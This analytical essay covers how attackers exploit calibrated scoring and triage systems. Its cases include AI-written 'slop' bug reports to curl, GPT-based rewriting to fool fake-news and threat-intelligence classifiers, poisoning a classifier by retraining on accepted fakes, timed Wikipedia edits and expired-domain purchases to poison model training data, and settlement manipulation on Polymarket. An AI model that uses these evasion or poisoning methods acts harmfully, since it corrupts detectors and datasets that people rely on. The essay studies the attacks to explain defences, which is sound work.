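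Language models made such reports easy to produce. According to Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), about 5% of the reports received in 2025 had proved genuine by early July, and about 20% were "AI slop", his term for worthless machine-written submissions. About two reports arrived each week, and each took three or four people half an hour to three hours, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours. At a 5% confirmation rate, that comes to 30 to 240 person-hours for every real vulnerability. Some of the volunteers had only three hours a week for curl.

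HackerOne, the platform that handled the reports, lowers the reputation of people whose reports are rejected. Stenberg considered this a weak deterrent because newcomers could open another account, which is the Sybil problem again.

Extra junk reports can't fully explain the fall from 15% to 5%. If the number of true reports had stayed the same, the total would have had to triple, and Stenberg later described the 2025 volume only as more than double that of earlier years. At two reports a week, 5% is about three real vulnerabilities in six months, or about half the earlier rate of roughly one a month. The number of true reports had probably fallen too, although with counts this small, some of the difference could be chance.

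On 1 February 2026, the project ended the bounty and moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub. Reports became less frequent, but Stenberg wrote in his newsletter of 12 February 2026 that it was too early to know why and that some slop had already arrived on GitHub. The project returned to HackerOne on 1 March, without the bounty. In *curl security moves again* (Stenberg, 2026), he wondered whether the move to GitHub itself had caused the drop, and whether returning would let the slop back in.

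Higher volume did not ruin the confirmation rate that Stenberg (2026) described in *High-Quality Chaos*. In April, Stenberg reported that volume had risen to about twice the 2025 rate and that the share of confirmed vulnerabilities was back at 15% to 16%. Nearly every report now involved AI, but slop was no longer a problem.

| Period | Volume | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to October 2024 | 477 reports in total | about 15% |
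| January to early July 2025 | about two a week | about 5% |
| April 2026 | about double the 2025 rate | 15% to 16% |

The volume of reports doubled from 2025 to 2026, but the share that were true roughly tripled, so there were about six times as many true reports. Higher volume alone therefore need not lower the rate, because the number of reports can change independently of their quality.

The cause of the recovery is less clear, because the bounty ended, the platform changed twice and the AI tools improved, all at around the same time. The platform is an unlikely explanation, since quality stayed high after the return to HackerOne. Better tools probably played a large part. In an informal poll by Stenberg, people from more than twenty other open-source projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, described the same trend, and not all of those projects had just closed a bounty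 programme. But people whose projects had seen a flood may have been more likely to reply.

There is also no evidence that anyone coordinated the reports of 2025. Stenberg thought some senders wanted money and many others believed they were helping. The case is therefore useful evidence of how a flood affects a rate and a team of reviewers, but it provides little evidence of how an attacker would respond to a defence.

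### Overload from good reports

The reviewers remained under pressure even as the reports improved. One Thursday in May 2026, curl received 18 reports in 24 hours, equal to two months' worth two years earlier, according to Stenberg's newsletter of 18 May 2026. By the end of that month, according to Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026), more than one report a day was arriving on average, four to five times as many as in 2024. A bad report used to take minutes to dismiss, but a true one requires the team to verify the flaw, write a patch, trace when the error entered the code and publish an advisory. A review team can therefore fall behind while the observed rate is rising, so an operator who watches only the rate could miss the overload.

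Later posts show no return of the slop. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg describes a batch of 45 claimed vulnerabilities that arrived in November 2026 from a scanning service run by Anthropic, an AI company. The curl team confirmed five of them, or 11.1%. It classed 36 as ordinary bugs, three as not bugs, and one as completely wrong.

Whether this was a good batch depends on what counts as a positive outcome. Only 11% of its reports were vulnerabilities, compared with 15% in the years up to 2024, but 41 of the 45, or 91%, described real defects, compared with 35% in those years. The team had also become stricter, rejecting some minor or far-fetched problems that it would once have accepted as low-severity vulnerabilities. Even under one standard, the decision could be close. In his newsletter of 18 April 2026, Stenberg mentions confirming a vulnerability and then reclassifying it as "just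 a bug". In a batch of 45, the difference between 11% and 15% is only about two reports, so a few such decisions could erase it.

### Reports that nobody has time to judge

A team that can't keep up has to leave some reports unread. The curl maintainers did this openly by accepting no vulnerability reports in July 2026. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) says the pause may have been the project's best decision in a long while. He thought delayed reports might arrive in a rush in August, with more duplicates than usual.

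A complete pause in review leaves a visible gap in the record, which a system can skip when it calculates rates. Partial review causes a subtler error, because the reports that staff read may not be typical. Suppose the triage team has time for only 800 of Group B's 2,800 reports during the flood. The true rate is 1.8%, but the recorded rate depends on which 800 the team reads and what happens to the rest.

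| How staff choose 800 reports | True reports found | Rate among reviewed reports | Rate if unread reports count as false |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | about 14 | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| Most promising first | 45 | 5.6% | 1.6% |
| Quickest to dismiss first | 5 | 0.6% | 0.2% |

Choosing reports at random and leaving the unread ones out of the count is the only method that gives the right rate, but it misses 36 of the 50 true reports. Reading the most promising reports first finds 45 of the 50 but makes the group look three times as reliable as it is. If the system then applied this inflated rate of 5.6% to the 2,000 unread reports, it would predict 112 true ones when there are five. With a threshold of 5%, it would recommend reading all 2,000.

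Clearing the easiest reports first, a natural response to a growing queue, has the worst result here. It finds the fewest true reports and lowers B's rate, which gives the team a reason to read fewer of B's reports the following week. If the team stops reading them altogether, the four-week recovery calculated earlier won't happen, because it depends on new labels.

Survey statisticians correct for uneven selection by weighting each case by one divided by its chance of being selected. The team could read the 400 most promising reports and a random 400 of the other 2,400. Each report in the random sample had a one-in-six chance of being read, so it counts six times. If the first group contains 40 true reports and the other 2,400 contain ten, the estimate is correct on average:

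(40 + 10)/2,800 = 1.8%.

The estimate for any one week may be fairly inaccurate, because the random sample will contain fewer than two true reports on average and none in about one week in six. The estimate would be 1.4% with no true reports in the sample and 2.3% with four. Both are well below the 5% threshold, so the error would not change the team's decision. However, half of the staff's reading time goes to reports that are almost all worthless.

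## Mimicry: whether a source can be told from its imitation

A flood of junk through Group B leaves Source A's rate at 50%, so the triage team can still rely on A's reports unless an attacker can pass off his own reports as A's.

### What 100 forgeries do to Source A

Suppose an attacker sends 100 false reports in one week and the system takes them for A's. A sends its usual 200, of which 100 are true. Let w be the share of forgeries in the group, r_A the share of A's own reports that are true and r_F the share of forgeries that are true. Then

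observed rate = (1 − w) × r_A + w × r_F.

Here w = 1/3, r_A = 0.5 and r_F = 0, so the group's observed rate is 33%, while its stated probability is still 50%. The gap is w × (r_A − r_F), or 17 percentage points, and ECE for the whole stream rises from zero to 4.5 points. Staff also spend 100 hours on the forgeries. If the same reports had come from Group B, staff would have ignored them at the 20% threshold.

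Recalibration lowers the group's stated probability to 33%, which is accurate for the group as a whole but now too low for the honest source.

| Reports | Number | Share true | Gap when the system states 50% | Gap when it states 33% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's own | 200 | 50% | 0 | −17 points |
| Forgeries | 100 | 0% | +50 points | +33 points |
| Whole group | 300 | 33% | +17 points | 0 |

The group is calibrated again, but the probability is too low for A's reports and too high for the forgeries. To regain its old rating, A would have to raise its accuracy from 50% to 75%, which is 150 true reports out of 200. With more than 300 forgeries a week, the group's rate would fall below 20%, and the team would stop reading A's reports, including the 100 true ones.

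The Brier score measures what the system loses by treating the two senders as one. Recalibration improves the group's score from 0.250 to 0.222, but recalibration alone can't reach the 0.167 that a system would score if it could recognise the forgeries, give them 0% and leave A at 50%.

### Copying a writer's style

Attackers have long used imitation against automated filters. In 2002, David Wagner and Paolo Soto described "mimicry attacks" on intrusion detectors, in which an intruder disguises an attack as a program's normal behaviour. In 2005, Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek showed that spammers could get past filters by adding words common in legitimate mail.

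Stylometry identifies authors by measurable habits such as sentence length and the use of small words like "of" and "upon", and it works well when writers aren't trying to deceive anyone. In *Adversarial Stylometry*, Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt (2012) tested it on people who were deliberately deceptive. They recruited 45 people online, none of them professional writers. Each supplied at least 6,500 words of earlier formal writing, read a 2,500-word extract from Cormac McCarthy's *The Road*, and then wrote about 500 words in his style describing their own day.

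Three classifiers, also trained on samples of McCarthy's prose, predicted the author. They attributed up to 67% of the imitations to McCarthy, depending on the classifier. Brennan and Greenstadt's *Practical Attacks Against Authorship Recognition Techniques* reports a smaller, earlier test in which imitators succeeded 68% to 91% of the time after 30 to 40 minutes' work.

A classifier's accuracy on honest writing poorly predicted how well it resisted imitation. One classifier, which compared authors' choices among synonyms, did very well on honest samples, but imitators fooled it as often as they fooled a much weaker classifier that used only nine simple measurements. The most resistant classifier used 557 features, mostly counts of common words, and mistook imitations for McCarthy's writing about half as often as the others did.

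The original experiment had no control group, so nobody knew how well the classifiers would have done on new essays by people who weren't disguising their style. Wang, Juola and Riddell (2026) added one in *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment*. They asked new participants to describe their neighbourhood and randomly assigned them to write normally, hide their style or imitate McCarthy. With ten candidate authors, a classifier like the most resistant one in the original study identified the writer of 37% of the normal essays and 22% of the imitations, compared with 10% for guessing.

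Imitation therefore made authors harder to identify, but Wang and colleagues conclude that the original study probably overstated the effect. The original study's baseline came from each person's earlier writing, where a classifier can use favourite topics as well as style to identify the author. The replication was small, with 17 imitators and 21 people in the control group, and it measured only how well imitators hid their own identity. The 67% figure remains the only estimate of how often an imitator passes as the target, which is the rate that matters for a triage system.

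Suppose the triage team uses a style check that accepts 90% of A's own reports and 67% of the forgeries. The group then contains 180 genuine reports, of which 90 are true, and 67 forgeries, so 36% of its reports are true, compared with 33% without the check. If the check accepted half as many forgeries, the rate would be 42%. In both cases, the check would also reject ten of A's true reports. These acceptance rates are illustrative, but they suggest that a style check of this quality would undo only part of the damage.

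### News rewritten in a trusted style

Language models can now imitate a source, which saves an attacker most of the effort. *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing* (Wu, Guo and Hooi, 2023) tested 13 text-based fake-news detectors by using GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to rewrite fake articles in the style of CNN and real ones in the style of the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid.

The articles came from three collections: PolitiFact (political news), GossipCop (celebrity news) and LUN, which mixes reliable news with satire, hoaxes and propaganda. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 before and after rewriting. F1 combines the share of a detector's calls that are right with the share of cases it finds. RoBERTa is a small language model trained on labelled articles, while GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-13B judged articles without such training. SheepDog is the researchers' own defence.

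| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 87.4 → 76.2 | 74.1 → 71.0 | 82.1 → 52.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.6 → 42.1 | 56.3 → 39.6 | 80.0 → 59.6 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 63.2 → 33.2 | 53.5 → 25.8 | 71.0 → 32.6 |
| SheepDog | 88.4 → 81.0 | 75.8 → 74.5 | 93.0 → 85.6 |

The largest drop was 38 points, for LLaMA2-13B on LUN. RoBERTa lost 30 points on LUN but only three on GossipCop, so the damage depends heavily on the dataset. Wu and colleagues think detectors trained on LUN rely more on style because its hoaxes, satire and propaganda are each written in a distinctive style.

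These figures probably overstate what mimicry alone can do. Some of the loss comes from real articles that detectors mistook for fakes after the tabloid rewrite, and someone spreading fake news doesn't need to rewrite real articles. The scores don't show how much of each drop came from each kind of error.

SheepDog trains on each article together with two rewritten versions, one sober and one sensational. The training penalises it for classifying the three differently, so it has to rely on what they have in common. It also learns to predict why an article is false, for example because it lacks credible sources. Nearly all of its improvement over RoBERTa comes from the rewritten versions. Without them, its score on restyled LUN articles fell from 85.6 to 53.3, barely better than RoBERTa's. Removing the reasons instead lowered the score only to 84.8.

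GPT-3.5 wrote both the training versions and the test articles, so SheepDog might have learned to discount only that model's style. But when LLaMA2 replaced GPT-3.5 in training, SheepDog still scored 81.9 on restyled LUN articles. A more basic limit is that SheepDog never checks claims against outside evidence, so even if it learns to ignore tone, it can't tell that a new and plausible claim is false.

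### Fake warnings in a threat-intelligence system

Newer language models are also easy to mislead. *False Alarms, Real Damage* (Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira, 2025; revised January 2026) examines systems that search social networks, forums and blogs for early warnings of cyberattacks. The attacker imitates genuine security warnings, a class of messages that the system trusts, rather than one particular sender.

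The researchers combined the designs of earlier systems into a pipeline with five stages. It collects text, uses a classifier to pick out messages about security, has analysts check these, scores the threats by severity, and passes them on for action. The last stage also feeds messages that analysts have confirmed back to the classifier as training data.

For the main test, GPT-4o rewrote 11,074 real security posts from Twitter so that they still looked like warnings but had nothing to do with security. A fake might describe a product upgrade in the format of a notice about a software flaw. Three security professionals removed 1,340 fakes that didn't look convincing, which left 9,734. The table shows the false-positive rate, the share of fakes each classifier accepted as security-related.

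| Classifier | First version of the fakes | Improved version | Improved version, from longer reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised neural network | 87% | 97% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 75% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 51% | 68% | 69% |

GPT-4o accepted most of the fakes even though it had written them. If half the messages were fake and each classifier accepted every genuine warning, only 51% of the messages accepted by the specialised network would be genuine, compared with 57% for GPT-4o and 60% for GPT-5-mini.

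The 97% is for fakes that Shafee and colleagues kept improving until they fooled a trained classifier often enough, after which the professionals discarded the weakest. An attacker who couldn't test his messages this way might do worse, although even the first version fooled the specialised network 87% of the time.

All three classifiers also tested only whether a message concerned security, not whether its warning was true. A perfect topic classifier would reject every fake in this test and still accept a false warning about a real product. Such false warnings are the greater danger for a triage system, and the false-positive rates don't measure them.

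Shafee and colleagues argue that accepted fakes cause harm at the later stages. They measured some of these steps and assumed others.

| Step | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier accepts fakes | Measured | 68% to 97% in the main test |
| Reworded copies of real warnings pass the classifier | Measured | 97,865 of 110,740 |
| Analysts become overloaded and lose trust in the system | Argued | No figure |
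| Analysts confirm the fakes | Assumed | 9,402 fakes go on to retraining |
| Retraining on confirmed fakes damages the classifier | Simulated | F1 falls from 0.93 to 0.57 |

The overload is plausible, given what happened to curl's maintainers, but no analyst in the study worked through a flooded queue. The evidence that analysts would confirm the fakes is weaker. The three professionals knew that every text was fake and had to say only whether it resembled a real warning. The study then counted the texts they kept as ones that analysts would confirm. An analyst at work could look up the product or the flaw and would probably reject many of the fakes.

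In the retraining simulation, the researchers labelled the 9,402 fakes that had fooled the specialised network "security-related" and added them to its training data in seven batches. After 4,500 fakes, about 29% of the positive labels were false, but the network's F1 score was still 0.90. After all 9,402, nearly half of the positive labels were false, and the network missed about half of the genuine warnings.

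The exact path of the decline is uncertain. The last 668 fakes lowered the score more than the first 4,500 had, and the published number of missed warnings for the fifth batch is too small to match the share reported beside it. The simulation still supports the general claim that accepted forgeries can damage a classifier if their false labels reach its training data, but it doesn't show how often that would happen with analysts who are free to check.

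### Participants who resemble honest ones

An attacker can also imitate honest behaviour. In the federated-learning attack described earlier, Lee and colleagues made the malicious participants' changes to the shared model look normal. That matters because the server that combines the changes often defends against attacks by giving less weight to any that look unusual. This attack affects everyone who uses the model, whereas each altered picture affects only one prediction.

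The table compares honest training with the strongest version of the attack that aims at overconfidence. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits.

| Test | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 91.6% → 91.1% | 3.1% → 5.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 68.6% → 67.6% | 1.6% → 13.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 36.2% → 37.6% | 15.6% → 38.2% |

On CIFAR-100, ECE rose by 145% while accuracy changed by less than two percentage points. The relative increase was much larger on CIFAR-10 because initial calibration was good, so it is fairer to compare the increases in percentage points. In the heart-rhythm test, the same attack led to 7.2 times as many unchecked errors.

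The malicious changes closely resembled honest ones. On a scale where 1 means that two changes point in exactly the same direction, they scored about 0.9 or higher, while cruder sabotage scored about 0.3 at most. Lee and colleagues also tried three methods of combining changes, all designed to resist sabotage. Two reduced accuracy to below about 50% without preventing the shift in confidence. The third, which compares each change with one computed from the server's own trusted data, preserved more accuracy but only partly prevented the shift.

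Recalibrating the finished model on 10 to 500 clean cases only partly helped. Temperature scaling worked best of the four methods tested, but it didn't reliably restore the original calibration.

Despite the imitation, tracking signed ECE during training clearly separated the attacked models from the honest one, even though their accuracy curves almost overlapped. Operators may find this check hard to run because it requires labelled cases that represent all the participants' data.

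### Proof of origin

Digital signatures let readers verify a report's source without judging resemblance. The source keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public one. Software combines the secret key with the report's text to produce a signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the text. If even one word of the report changes, the check fails, and a forger without the secret key can't make a new valid signature.

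If Source A signs its reports, all 100 forgeries fail the check and the system can treat them like reports from anyone else. A's rate returns to 50%. Group B's falls from 6.25% to 5.6% because it now contains 50 true reports out of 900. Better imitation of A's style doesn't help the forger. This is a large advantage over stylometry now that language models can copy a style easily.

Signatures do not help sources that have no key or no record yet. A new key shows only that the same party signed two reports, so an honest newcomer still has to build a record. Anonymous sources can do this under a pseudonym, but many of the forum posts that threat-intelligence systems collect come from people who have no reason to do so.

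The system also needs a reliable way to learn which key belongs to A. If an attacker can register his own key under A's name, or a name that staff mistake for it, his signatures will pass every check.

### When the real account is hijacked

A signature proves that someone used A's key. If an attacker steals the key or takes over A's account, the attacker's reports carry valid signatures, and the mixture formula applies again. Shafee and colleagues note the same problem with lists of trusted sources, which can become outdated or include a source that an attacker has compromised.

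The team can still watch the share of A's reports that prove true. By the 99% interval used earlier, a source whose reports are true half the time should show a rate between 43% and 57% in a week of 300 reports. A hijacker who adds 100 false reports lowers the rate to 33%, so the team would notice as soon as the labels came in. If he locks A out and sends only false reports, ten investigations should be enough to raise suspicion, since ten false reports in a row would have about one chance in 1,000 of occurring by luck.

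A patient hijacker is harder to spot. In an average week, he could add up to 39 false reports to A's 200 before the rate left its normal range. Pooling four weeks of data would reduce that to 19 a week, but the team would take longer to react. An attacker who needs only one false report to succeed would not visibly change the rate.

The team therefore needs evidence that doesn't depend on the account, and the content of the warning could provide it. Shafee and colleagues suggest comparing each warning with databases of known flaws and attack methods, which would catch an invented reference number or a claim that contradicts a database entry. They haven't tested this. It would also help least with warnings about flaws that no database lists yet, and those warnings are the main reason to monitor informal sources.

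Independent corroboration, which they also propose without testing, can work for new claims too. Of the 300 reports under A's name, 100 are true. If a second source confirms 40% of true reports and 2% of false ones, it confirms 40 true reports and four false ones, so a confirmed report is true 91% of the time. Of the 256 unconfirmed reports, 60 are true, or 23%. Both groups are above the 20% threshold, so the team would still investigate every report, but it could start with the confirmed ones.

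This depends on the second source being independent. Suppose the attacker controls another account and uses it to confirm all 100 of his forgeries. There are now 142 confirmed reports, of which 40 are true.

| Who confirms reports | Confirmed reports that are true | Unconfirmed reports that are true |
|---|---|---|
| An honest second source only | 91% | 23% |
| The honest source and the attacker's second account | 28% | 38% |

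In the second case, confirmation makes a report less likely to be true. A system that only counted confirmations would send staff to the forgeries first. The same error can arise without a second hijacking, if two honest sites repeat one false post and the system counts them as independent confirmations. Signatures help by showing that two reports came from different keys, but they can't show that different people hold the keys or that each person learned of the problem separately.

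Corroboration also takes time. Research cited by Shafee and colleagues found that relevant posts appeared on Twitter up to 148 days before the US national vulnerability database disclosed the flaw. A team that waited for official confirmation would avoid most forgeries, but in such a case it would leave its systems exposed for almost five months. It could instead respond to a single signed warning with a simple precaution, such as checking whether it uses the affected product, and wait for a second source before doing anything more demanding.

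## Timing: whether long-run calibration protects a single decision

A hijacker with 100 false reports to send under Source A's name can choose when to send them. Suppose he sends them all in one week of the year, after the system's last update, and the triage team must decide that week whether to act on A's reports without investigating them first. Acting on a report takes an hour and saves two and a half hours if the report is true, so on average it saves more time than it takes when more than 40% of the reports are true.

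The system still states 50%, so the team acts. Only 100 of the week's 300 reports are true, or 33%. The team spends 300 hours to save 250, whereas in a normal week it would spend 200 to save the same 250. At the end of the year, someone compares the stated 50% with the observed rate:

(52 × 100)/(52 × 200 + 100) = 49.5%.

For a calibrated source with 10,500 reports, the 99% interval used earlier puts the rate between 48.7% and 51.3%, so the annual check does not detect a problem.

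### How much error one week can hold

Let e be the average size of the gap between stated probability and true rate over T equal periods. The gaps add up to eT and none is negative, so the largest possible gap in one period is eT, which occurs when all the others are zero. An average error of one percentage point over 52 weeks therefore allows an error of 52 points in one week. In the example, a gap of 17 points in one week adds 0.3 points to the yearly average, or 0.5 if weeks are weighted by their number of reports. If the check averages signed gaps, a single gap can exceed T times the average, because errors in opposite directions cancel.

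To rule out a gap of more than 5 points in any week, the annual average gap would have to be below 5/52, or about 0.1 points. Detecting an average gap that small would take about 1.7 million reports, which A would need 160 years to send. The guarantees for adaptive forecasters, including the coverage bound for adaptive conformal inference, also apply to averages, so they have the same weakness.

A weekly check would catch the forgeries, but only once the labels arrive, which is after the decision.

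An attacker can exploit this delay by acting just before an update, in small steps across many updates, or between an offence and the bad rating that follows it.

### Just before an update

The same 100 forgeries do a different kind of harm if they arrive just before an update. If the team labels them promptly and the system uses a one-week window, A's stated probability falls to 33% for the following week. The team then ignores 200 honest reports and loses the 50 hours it would have gained from them.

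Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found a similar weakness in Wikipedia, which supplies training text for many language models. Developers use periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia instead of the live site. Editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot permanently keeps whatever text was on the page when it was copied. Pages are copied in a predictable order and at a predictable pace, so the researchers could estimate when most articles would be copied to within about 30 minutes.

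The researchers combined their predictions of snapshot timing with 18 months of editing history, without editing any articles themselves. About 32% of reversions in that history came more than an hour after the edit. Under cautious assumptions, they estimated that 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits would get into the English snapshot. In the other languages they studied, the estimate ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller encyclopedias were often more exposed because their snapshots were easier to predict.

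Nobody is likely to corrupt 6.5% of Wikipedia, because the site limits how fast people can edit and blocks offenders. But an attacker targeting only a few articles could try repeatedly, and earlier experiments planted errors in models by altering as little as 0.001% of the training data.

Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order over 24 hours, which would force an attacker to keep an edit in place much longer. Given an average review time of 2.5 hours, they calculate that this would protect about 1 − 2.5/24, or 90%, of articles, provided the attacker doesn't use other accounts to restore deleted edits. Wikipedia could also delay each snapshot by a day and include corrections trusted editors make in the meantime. Of the bad edits that editors eventually revert, they catch about half within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a day's delay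 would cut the share that slips through from 50% to 10%. Both defences are weaker for pages that few people watch.

Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the problem, but the paper records no change to the snapshots. A related attack is possible because many image datasets are only lists of web addresses. Someone can buy an expired address and replace its picture after the dataset's creators have checked it. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either of two large datasets. In response, six of the datasets in the study now publish hashes, digital fingerprints that show whether a picture has changed. But checking hashes also rules out pictures with harmless changes, such as resizing. Of 2.9 million pictures from a 2018 dataset that were still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched their originals.

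### In small steps

A more patient attacker can spread the change over many updates. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, studied a detector that learns normal network traffic patterns from past data and flags departures from them. In their "boiling frog" attack, the attacker adds a little more misleading traffic before each retraining, until the real attack falls within the detector's normal range. Their defence uses statistics that a minority of extreme values can't easily distort.

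The same approach would work on Source A. Suppose the hijacker sends enough false reports to lower A's rate by three percentage points each week, from 50% to 20% over ten weeks. A team that compares each week with the one before would see nothing unusual, because an honest source's weekly rate can vary by nine points in either direction. A team that compares each week with the original 50% would notice in about the third week, when the rate reaches 41%. But a fixed baseline also triggers an alarm whenever an honest source really changes, and recalibration is meant to handle such changes.

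Gradual poisoning does not always succeed. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) tested it on neural-network detectors, using ten attacks from a water-treatment testbed. The search algorithms found a way to get only four of the attacks through without an alert or extra false alarms. One of those four was already too small to trigger the alarm and needed no poisoning. With a stricter setting, the algorithms failed on that one too. The physical plant probably made poisoning harder, since a false reading from one sensor has to be consistent with the others. An observed rate is easier to shift, because each false report lowers it regardless of what the other reports contain.

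### Before the bad ratings arrive

Reputation systems give attackers another delay to exploit. In 2006, Yan Sun and colleagues described the on-off attack, in which a participant alternates between good and bad behaviour to keep an acceptable trust score. A long good record makes this easier. *Reward-based Blockchain Infrastructure for 3D IC Supply Chain Provenance* (2024), a study of computer-chip supply chains, simulates suppliers whose defect rate is 0.1% for 500,000 transactions and then rises to 0.15% or 0.2% for another 500,000. A supplier whose rate doubled to 0.2% would end with a lifetime average of only 0.15%. The study's scoring scheme eventually reflected the higher defect rates, but buyers who ordered soon after the change would have relied on an outdated reputation.

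*The Reputation Lag Attack* (Sirur and Muller, 2019) models how long news of an offence takes to spread. Users exchange news at random moments, and each user judges the attacker by the good and bad acts they have heard about. If old acts count as much as recent ones, the attacker does best by cooperating first, waiting for the good news to spread, and then cheating as many people as possible before they reject him. Faster communication between users always hurts the attacker on average.

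The two researchers also prove that deciding whether an attacker can commit a given number of offences is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This gives defenders little protection, because an attacker doesn't need the best possible plan. Someone who commits r offences a day gets through roughly r × L of them if the defender takes L days to learn of them. A hijacker who sends 20 false reports a day gets 140 past a team that takes a week to label them, but only 20 past a team that takes a day.

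Sirur and Muller knew of no well-documented cases of the reputation lag attack in real systems, and an earlier simulation by other researchers had found it less profitable than its alternatives. In Sirur and Muller's later simulations, reported in *Properties of Reputation Lag Attack Strategies* (2022), attackers did clearly better with a delay than without one.

### Five-minute bets on Bitcoin

Timing attacks on prediction markets are much better documented. In February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price is at least as high at the end of a five-minute period as at the start, and nothing otherwise. A trader who holds "up" contracts can profit by buying Bitcoin itself in the last few seconds, if the purchase raises the price to its starting level or above.

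In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) examined 16,073 of these contracts from the eight weeks to 8 April. The contracts settled on a price that Chainlink, a data service, compiled from many exchanges. Traders who profit from price differences keep prices on those exchanges close together, so a large purchase on Binance, the biggest, could move the combined price too. In a typical five-minute period, people traded about 105,000 contracts on Polymarket and $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance, but a manipulator has to outweigh only the last few seconds of Bitcoin trading. Bitcoin's price typically changed by less than 0.07% over the five minutes, so a small price change could be enough to alter the outcome.

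After the launch, the imbalance between buying and selling on Binance in the final ten seconds of each period, relative to the rest of the period, was about 50% higher than in July to October 2025. Price movements in those seconds grew by 15%. The surge was about 3.9 times as large in contracts where a push could most easily change the result, the roughly 6% still priced between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the close, as in the others.

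About a quarter of the price movement in the close contests, and a tenth in the rest, then reversed within ten seconds. Genuine news should have a lasting effect on Bitcoin's price, whereas a purchase meant only to push the price across a line should not. Most of the movement lasted, so the final seconds probably also included plenty of ordinary trading.

### How the researchers infer manipulation

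Dai and colleagues divided the imbalance in each contract's final ten seconds by the typical ten-second imbalance earlier in the same five minutes. They classed the top tenth, 1,613 contracts with a ratio of at least 16, as manipulated. The ratio doesn't use the contract's price or result. The one-tenth cut-off is a convention, so it doesn't measure how common manipulation was.

The table shows how often the underdog, the side with the lower price, won. "Late push" means the contract met the test for manipulation and the late Bitcoin trading favoured the underdog. The last two columns cover August to October 2026, after Polymarket began settling on a 60-second average.

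| Favourite's price | Single price, normal | Single price, late push | Average price, normal | Average price, late push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 cents | 41% | 65% | 46% | 24% |
| 60–70 cents | 29% | 68% | 33% | 16% |
| 70–80 cents | 18% | 54% | 24% | 23% |
| 80–90 cents | 9% | 54% | 13% | 12% |
| 90 cents or more | 1% | 34% | 2% | 2.5% |

Under the original rule, a late push on the Bitcoin price reversed the expected outcome in a third of the contracts that had seemed almost certain. A $1,000 bet on the unlikely outcome at 10 cents per contract would buy 10,000 contracts and pay $3,420 on average, before subtracting the cost of the Bitcoin trades.

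We can tell from these win rates that late trading decided results, but not why people traded. A large Bitcoin purchase helps the "up" side whatever its purpose. The purchases could be innocent hedging, where dealers who have sold "up" contracts buy Bitcoin to offset their risk. Dai and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this. First, when one side is almost certain to win, the contract's value hardly responds to Bitcoin's price, so dealers have little to hedge. Second, dealers' exposure built up throughout the five minutes, while the matching Bitcoin purchases came in a burst at the end.

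The researchers traced the profits through Polymarket's public records. They labelled a wallet (a trading account) a manipulator if it had traded in at least five manipulated contracts and made at least $2,000 on them in total. The label fit 821 of about 243,000 wallets. Together, these wallets gained $8.2 million on manipulated contracts and roughly broke even on the rest. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million on the manipulated contracts, and dealers lost $0.6 million.

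The $8.2 million estimate of manipulators' earnings is probably too high. It leaves out fees and any losses on Bitcoin trades, and it includes some traders who were merely lucky, because the wallets were chosen by their profits. Lucky traders would also break even on other contracts, so comparing profits there doesn't separate them from manipulators. A better test would choose the wallets using half of the manipulated contracts and measure their profits on the other half. The evidence that late trading changed results is stronger than the evidence about who profited.

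### When the attacker changes the outcome

When Rasooly and Rozzi moved prices on Manifold, they changed forecasts of events that their bets could not affect. On Polymarket, a late push to Bitcoin's price changed the event itself. Bitcoin finished higher, so a trader who had correctly judged its value a minute earlier still lost the bet. Hanson and Oprea argue that manipulators attract informed traders, but those traders offer little protection here, because better information about Bitcoin's value doesn't stop someone from moving its price in the last ten seconds.

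The record here is correct, unlike in label sabotage, which falsifies the record and leaves the event alone, so more careful record-keeping would not help. A price of 95 cents may have been a good forecast of what would have happened without the push. In the study, favourites priced at 90 cents or more won 99% of normal contracts but only about 81% of manipulated ones. Recalibrating on both groups together would fit neither, just as a single rate for A's reports and the forgeries fitted neither.

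In the triage example, the equivalent would be a sender who reports a fault and then causes it, which would give the sender an excellent observed rate. The attack requires some control over the event, so it threatens bets on a price much more than bets on the weather.

### Longer contracts and averaged prices

Polymarket's fifteen-minute contracts settled under the same rule and were the most heavily traded of these bets before February. But the imbalance at their close rose by only about 7%, with no measurable effect on Bitcoin's price and no reversal.

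Dai and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which traders buy or sell Bitcoin one at a time. Each order comes from someone who knows its true value with probability π and is otherwise random. A late push changes the result only if the earlier buys and sells nearly cancel out. After an even number n of orders, the chance that they cancel exactly is

C(n, n/2) × ((1 − π²)/4)^(n/2),

where C(n, n/2) is the number of ways to arrange n/2 buys and n/2 sells. If 30% of orders are informed, this chance is 46% after two orders, 15% after ten and 1% after fifty.

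The extra time may not fully explain why the surge was smaller in the fifteen-minute contracts. It was about 86% smaller, but tripling the number of orders would make such near-ties only about 42% rarer if none of the orders were informed. The data on those contracts also come from before the five-minute contracts launched, and fewer traders may have discovered the tactic by then.

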